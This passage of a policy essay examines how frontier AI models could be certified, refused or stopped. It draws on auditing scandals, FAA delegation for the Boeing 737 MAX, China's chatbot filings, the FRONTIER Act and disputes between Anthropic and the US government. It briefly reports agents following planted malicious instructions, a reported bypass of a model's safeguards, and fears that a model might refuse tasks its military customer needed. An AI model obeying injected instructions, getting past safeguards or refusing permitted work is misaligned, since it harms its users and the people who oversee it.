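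Her argument is persuasive against holding certifiers liable for mistakes they couldn't have avoided. But it doesn't justify the protection the FRONTIER Act would give an IVO that skipped a test it had promised to run. A court can recognize that carelessness without deciding what fairness means.

Langenbucher proposes transparency in place of strict liability. Certifiers would publish their general methods and standards, and issue a short certificate or score for each company that explains what they tested without revealing the company's secrets. Outsiders and rival certifiers could then criticize weak methods before anything went wrong. Certifiers would lose some of their competitive advantage, and she concedes that transparency might lock in standards too early. Publishing methods could also help developers prepare for the test, so certifiers would have to disclose how they test but not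 the questions.

She would also require certifiers to be accredited and independent, like Europe's notified bodies. Each developer would have a group, similar to an audit committee, to which certifiers could report concerns without going through the managers whose work they were examining. Its members would have to understand AI and be independent of management, and she admits such people are hard to find. Some companies have already given part of this job to existing board committees. Citigroup uses its technology committee, and Lockheed Martin divides the work among three committees.

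### Enron's auditor

The idea of a stronger audit committee owes much to the collapse of Enron, a Houston energy company that hid debts and inflated its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work.

Andersen's partners knew Enron was a risky client. At a meeting in February 2001, they discussed whether to keep it and noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year. Andersen kept Enron as a client. Carl Bass, an accounting expert at the firm, had objected to some of Enron's methods. After Enron complained about him, Andersen took him off its Enron work.

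Staff at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, destroyed large numbers of Enron documents as the SEC began asking questions in 2001. Enron went bankrupt that December. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions. By then the firm had shrunk from a onetime 85,000 employees to a few hundred.

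Andersen's fate is weaker evidence that reputation disciplines auditors than is often claimed. Clients left quickly, but the firm already faced that risk when it decided to keep Enron, and the risk wasn't enough to make the partners listen to Bass. The criminal case was also about the shredding, not the quality of the audits, so the lesson for other firms was partly to keep their documents.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers auditors, writes auditing standards, inspects firms and can punish them. It barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit and made the partners in charge of an audit rotate every five years. It also gave the client's audit committee, instead of its managers, the job of hiring and overseeing the auditor, though the client still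 pays the auditor. Langenbucher points out that the act didn't fundamentally change auditors' liability, so Congress was relying mainly on inspection and auditor independence.

### Does inspection make auditors better?

A PCAOB inspector picks some of a firm's audits and checks whether the evidence in the files supports the auditor's opinion. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years, even if nothing has gone wrong. This would be a great advantage for AI, where a bad certifier might go years without a disaster.

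The best evidence that inspection works comes from auditors outside the United States. Some countries let the PCAOB inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States, while others refused for years. Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors exposed to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls than auditors who were not. Their clients also appeared to manipulate their earnings less, which suggests that the audits had improved, whereas more warnings alone might have reflected only greater caution.

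Inspection also changed who was in the market. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies after Sarbanes-Oxley. These tended to be the weaker firms, and their clients generally got better audits from the firms that replaced them. An AI inspector could drive out bad certifiers in the same way, but a field with a dozen qualified organizations can't lose many without running short of certifiers.

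Inspectors still find a lot of poor work. In 2024, they concluded that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 39 percent of inspected audits, down from 46 percent in 2023. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 percent. Inspectors choose many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A deficiency also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Even so, a 20 percent rate at the largest firms is not a good result more than 20 years after Enron.

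Inspected firms can cheat too. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from current and former PCAOB employees. Some KPMG staff then improved the files for those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. AI certifiers and their inspectors will recruit from the same small pool of experts, so they should expect similar leaks.

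The PCAOB's position has become less secure. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision on procedural grounds, but the SEC's chairman pushed out the head of the board that summer. By early 2026 the SEC had appointed a new chair, a former partner at one of the four firms the board inspects, and replaced most of the other members. The board still inspects auditors, but how strictly it inspects them depends partly on who runs the SEC.

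The FRONTIER Act has some parts of an inspection system. IVOs would have to keep their supporting materials for at least five years and show them to the Under Secretary on request. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. But the bill requires no regular inspections. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the Under Secretary would have no appropriated budget and no fixed term. By comparison, the PCAOB had a budget of about $400 million in 2025.

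### Taking a license from one of the few

Arthur Andersen's collapse left four large audit firms, and governments have been reluctant to lose another. In 2005 KPMG admitted to helping wealthy clients evade taxes, but prosecutors agreed not to pursue a conviction if the firm paid $456 million and changed its practices. An indictment alone might have destroyed KPMG and left hundreds of large companies looking for an auditor. The remaining firms may have concluded that they were too important to close.

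Even a short suspension can put an auditor out of business. In 2006 Japan's financial regulator suspended ChuoAoyama, one of the country's largest auditors, for two months after some of its accountants had helped a cosmetics company falsify its accounts. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012) found that about a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients left after the suspension. The firm closed the following year. Lawsuits against auditors were rare in Japan, so the clients probably left because the firm's signature had lost value. They also had other large auditors to choose from.

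An AI developer whose IVO is closed might be unable to find another. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies would have to hire an IVO. Suppose there are two IVOs, one with three of these clients and the other with two. If the Under Secretary closed the larger one, the other would need to serve all five developers. At six specialists per client, its staff would have to grow from 12 to 30. The bill gives developers no grace period to find a replacement, and those without an IVO could face fines of up to $1 million a day through no fault of their own.

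The bill also requires revocation once the Under Secretary makes one of the listed findings. This strict rule could lead to leniency, because an official who doesn't want to close an IVO can avoid making the finding. The bill offers few lighter penalties. For example, it forbids IVOs to lie in their reports but sets fines only for developers. Prosecutors might still be able to use the general law against false statements to the government.

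Regulators in other fields have used partial bans. In 2015 the SEC made S&P stop rating one type of commercial mortgage security for a year. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator barred EY from taking on new listed clients for two years because of its work for Wirecard, but let it keep its existing ones. An IVO that missed a biological danger could lose the right to assess biological risks but keep assessing cybersecurity risks. Officials are more likely to impose a partial ban than a full one, so an IVO has more reason to fear it.

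If a notified body loses its designation under the EU's AI Act, its clients' certificates can generally stay valid for nine months, provided that the authorities see no danger and another notified body takes responsibility for the systems. The Under Secretary could write a similar rule for IVOs. That rule would work only if the replacement body had enough staff to take on the systems, so a government with one or two private certifiers might need a public office ready to do the work.

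## When the government certifies, refuses or stops a model

The government offices that test frontier models in the United States and Britain can't keep a model off the market, though other parts of a government sometimes can, as the US Commerce Department showed in June 2026.

### Testers without a veto

The administration recently renamed the American office, part of the Commerce Department, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The office tests models under agreements with their developers. President Trump's executive order of June 2 added a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before release, mainly to check for hacking and other national security risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

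ABC News reports that the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If the center split that evenly across five leading developers, it would have $2 million to spend on each, less than Brundage and colleagues estimate one permanent audit team would cost. The center's first director of the year was fired within days and the second resigned, and it has had no permanent head since.

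Two former officials said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the center more money and attention, while critics fear that officials will soften or suppress its findings. Outsiders can't easily check whether this happens, because the center no longer publishes its reports.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement, but it publishes much of its research.

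OpenAI has proposed making the American center's tests compulsory before release. The center still couldn't block a model, and a developer could release one if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a rule binds developers only as far as the center has the capacity to test their models. If three companies submitted models in the same month and the center could test only one, the other two could release theirs untested. The institute adds that with only about five frontier labs, having the government assess models might be faster than building a private industry to do it.

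### State permission in China

China requires companies to pass a government review before they offer most chatbots to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company first assesses its own service or hires someone to do so. It then files the results with a provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can try the chatbot and ask for changes before the national office decides. The process is legally a filing, but it works much like a license.

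A 2024 technical document that later became the basis of a national standard lists 31 risks. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or damaging the country's image. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 percent of those it is supposed to answer. The questions it is supposed to answer include some about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

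The medical chatbot from the first section, which gives dangerous advice in 24 of every 1,000 answers, could easily pass the general test. It would fail the refusal test if it answered 6 of every 100 questions it was supposed to refuse.

China's regulator had approved 302 services by the end of 2024. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which the Center for American Progress counts among the companies developing frontier models, offer chatbots under this system. Requiring state permission evidently doesn't have to stop an industry. But the Chinese system is weak evidence that permission prevents catastrophes, because its criteria mostly concern chatbots' output to the public, and the rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

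It also shows how a government can combine safety and censorship in one test. The regulator publishes the names of approved services but generally doesn't explain why it holds one back, so outsiders can't tell whether a chatbot was delayed for giving bad medical advice or for answers about the Communist Party that were unacceptable to the regulator.

### The regulator that let Boeing check Boeing

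Amodei models his approach to AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The FAA must approve an aircraft design before American airlines can fly it. But it has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so the law lets it delegate some of the work to the manufacturer's employees.

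When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees could act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing selected, paid and managed them, and an FAA office of about 40 people oversaw them. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans, each covering part of the approval work. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

One new feature was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, relying on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they hadn't known about it.

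Boeing assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS fault within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and considered the result catastrophic. A House committee found in 2020 that at least four of the Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA knew about this, and none reported it to the agency. Boeing had a commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training for pilots.

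A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia the following March, killing 346 people in total. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. As the public certifier, the FAA had undisputed power to ground the MAX, but it waited too long, acting three days after the second crash, when China, the EU and many others had already done so.

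The official inquiries reached different conclusions about delegation. The House committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the authorized employees who responded saw potential for undue pressure. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that the FAA should keep improving it. These conclusions are compatible if delegation works for familiar parts but the agency must check new and dangerous ones itself.

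Congress chose roughly that course in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new manufacturer employee who will act for it and assign experts to advise these employees. It must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings about a critical design feature. Manufacturers must disclose more safety information, and their managers may not interfere with the employees doing the FAA's work. But the law didn't end delegation, which Congress had encouraged the FAA to expand in a different law passed weeks before the first crash.

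A small AI office would face the same pressure. It might accept a developer's own test results because it lacked the resources to repeat them, or examine an early version of a model and miss a later change that made it more dangerous. A developer can't fire a government certifier, but the certifier may still have too few people to find out what the developer left out.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 12, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, although it had shown the government the model before release. According to Xinhua, the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cut off all its customers because it couldn't reliably tell which of them were citizens.

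On June 26 the department let Anthropic give a limited group of vetted users access to Mythos 5, and four days later it lifted the controls. HSF Kramer calls the restrictions the first use of export controls to limit foreign access to frontier models. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government because its Canadian staff had lost access. Anthropic didn't sue, and HSF Kramer advises companies in its position to consider negotiating, which may be faster.

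The law also gives companies a reason to negotiate. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the statute under which courts normally review federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers, but it is harder to argue that the evidence was poor.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO could refer a model to the Secretary, but the Secretary could also act without a referral.

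The order could be limited to certain users or uses. For example, a Secretary worried about hacking could restrict the model's hacking tools without cutting off every customer.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary needs | A preliminary determination | A written finding with facts and reasons |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable any number of times on new findings |
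| Hearing | At the Commerce Department, if the developer applies within 10 days | None required beyond the hearing on the provisional order |
| Court review | None before a final order, except for constitutional claims | Federal court in Washington, with a right to appeal |
| Publication | Not required, though Congress gets a copy within three days | Required, with redactions allowed |

The Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the risk was too urgent. The Secretary would have 30 days to decide on an application for a hearing. The Secretary would also have to share the information behind the order and would bear the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports it. A developer that violated an order could owe up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

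The legal threshold may be lower than "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Taken literally, only the risk has to be present, so a model with a small but material chance of helping someone start an epidemic next year might qualify today.

Before making a finding, the Secretary must apply any methods the Commerce Department has published for assessing the risk. If it has published none, the bill doesn't require a technical assessment, so a Secretary who wants more freedom has a reason not to publish any.

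The bill's strongest limit is that this procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an action that bypassed it. But an official might cite another reason, such as espionage or protecting military secrets, and rely on export controls again. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review whatever legal authority the government uses, and suggests that Congress might also be able to override a restriction.

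### Blocking a model before it exists

Emergency orders apply to models that already present a danger or are about to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would also let the government block risky training. His proposal includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor. He opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states could then build powerful AI first.

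He argues that training should be regulated because some dangers begin before release. A company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and a thief can steal one. If each model helps build a more capable one, outsiders may have little time to check any of them.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed its next model's main training by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and will try a 14-day wait of its own. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure, a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead, which is why he wants the rule to bind everyone. A rule that binds everyone can also protect whichever company is ahead when it takes effect, and critics have already accused Amodei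 of seeking a rule for that reason.

A decision to block training would be harder to check than a decision to block a release. The FAA can test-fly a prototype aircraft, but officials deciding whether to allow training would have no model to test. They would have to rely on evidence from smaller or earlier models and on the developer's plans.

Suppose officials review ten proposed training runs, of which two would produce a dangerous model, and their forecasts are right 80 percent of the time. On average they would block 1.6 of the dangerous runs and 1.6 of the eight safe ones, so half of the models they blocked would have been safe. Nobody would find out which half, because none of those models would exist, so the officials would never get the feedback that an aviation regulator gets from a crash or a clean record. Blocking the runs could still be justified if a dangerous model might kill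 thousands of people.

Anthropic's June framework would give an agency authority over releases. The company seems aware that such power could be abused, and the framework calls for "procedural, judicial, and structural" safeguards against overbroad discretion. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, may find more support after Democrats take control of Congress in January. But Democrats could face a "potentially chilly response" from the White House, Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

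### Have governments used security findings as leverage?

The best-documented American case began with a contract dispute in which Anthropic refused to drop its objections to the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply chain risk. Under that designation, the Pentagon can remove Anthropic's models from its systems and bar them from defense work.

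Two courts reached different conclusions about the government's decisions to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

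Officials applied a security label to an American developer during a dispute over what its product should be allowed to do, and one court considered this a punishment for criticism. The case doesn't involve a safety certificate, and a military customer may have good reason to avoid a supplier that could refuse its orders.

The evidence that the June export controls were a punishment is weaker. The administration was already in court with Anthropic, which makes the timing suspicious. But someone had reportedly found a way around the safeguards, and the controls ended after 18 days. OpenAI, which had much better relations with the administration, also had to wait until July 8 for approval to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank highly critical of Trump, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

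A government can also use accurate findings to promote its own companies. In September 2025 the American testing center reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance and of the danger of relying on foreign AI. The measurement may well be right, but a buyer in Brazil or India would want someone outside the United States and China to repeat it.

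Other fears remain hypothetical. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats, or could secretly demand changes to a model's outputs. It documents no case of either, but both are harder to rule out while the government's testing framework remains secret.

### Reasons, deadlines and appeals

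Written reasons help most when they tell the developer what to change. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The authority published its reasons and, in April, a list of conditions, such as giving users more information and checking their ages. OpenAI met enough of them to restore the service on April 28. Even people who disagreed with the decision could see what the authority had asked for and whether the conditions related to privacy.

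The FRONTIER Act would similarly require each order to state the criteria for lifting it and, if the developer could fix the problem, how to fix it. This would make it easier to spot a demand unrelated to safety, but an official could still make that demand by phone and cite a real safety problem in the order.

Expiry dates shift some of the burden back to the government, because a final order would end after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on current facts. A temporary order can still do lasting damage. The invented developer from the second section lost $50 million in profit from a 60-day delay. At the same rate, a 45-day provisional order would cost it $37.5 million, and a final order lasting the full 90 days would add $75 million, for a total of $112.5 million.

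Appeals may come too late for the same reason. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length would have ended before any court could consider the evidence. If the Secretary never issued a final order, no court would review the provisional one except on constitutional grounds. The Secretary couldn't issue another provisional order on the same facts, which would at least prevent a series of unreviewed orders.

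Anthropic's case about the supply chain label took about seven months to reach the September ruling. For the hypothetical developer, an 18-day negotiation would cost $15 million in profit, while a seven-month ban would cost about $175 million unless a judge lifted it sooner. Most companies would negotiate even if they were sure of winning, also because they would have to bring their next model to the same officials. The right to appeal would be more useful if a judge could quickly review the evidence behind a provisional order, in private if necessary.

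Separating the people who test a model from those who decide whether to allow it could make political pressure more visible. If the testers published a finding of low risk and a minister banned the model anyway, the minister would have to explain why. Similarly, in American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and often criticizes the FAA, but it doesn't have the FAA's power to ground aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent of the Transportation Department in the 1970s.

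The FRONTIER Act separates these roles only partly. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security and would have to consult them, but could ignore their advice. The Secretary could also choose the officer who runs a developer's hearing. An IVO's report would come from outside the department, but the Under Secretary would license the IVO. A testing center that had its own budget, a director with a fixed term, and a duty to publish would give a court better evidence of whether the Secretary had followed the science.

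The Constitution also sets some limits on officials. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a regulator may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the regulator dislikes. The National Rifle Association had accused New York's financial regulator of pressing insurers to cut ties with it. An official who threatened to withhold an AI certificate unless a chatbot praised the president would probably violate the same principle, but the developer would need proof of the threat and would have to be willing to sue.

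### Can a private certifier hold public power?

American courts have also limited what private bodies can decide for others. A 1935 law let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal set maximum working hours for the whole industry if representatives of most miners agreed. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave some companies power over competitors with opposing interests. Four years later, the court upheld a revised law under which private boards proposed prices and a public commission could reject or change them.

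The court applied this distinction again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidize phone and internet service, and a private nonprofit estimates how much the fund will need. Challengers argued that the commission almost always accepted the nonprofit's estimates. The court upheld the arrangement, six votes to three, because the nonprofit only advises and the commission makes the final decision.

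IVOs under the FRONTIER Act would probably satisfy this test, because they can't block a model themselves. A law that forbade release without a private certifier's approval would be more vulnerable, especially if no agency could overrule a refusal. The timing of government review might also matter. In 2024 a federal appeals court said that FINRA, a private body, probably couldn't expel a brokerage firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision, because expulsion would put the firm out of business. An AI start-up that was refused certification could make a similar argument.

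The standards body that OpenAI has discussed with Google and Anthropic would come closest to the problem in *Carter Coal* if the law let it keep a smaller competitor's model off the market. Giving an agency the final decision would probably solve the legal problem. But *Consumers' Research* suggests that courts will look mainly at whether the agency can reject the body's recommendations, and much less at how often it does. An agency with too few people to test a model could approve whatever the body recommended and still satisfy the Constitution.
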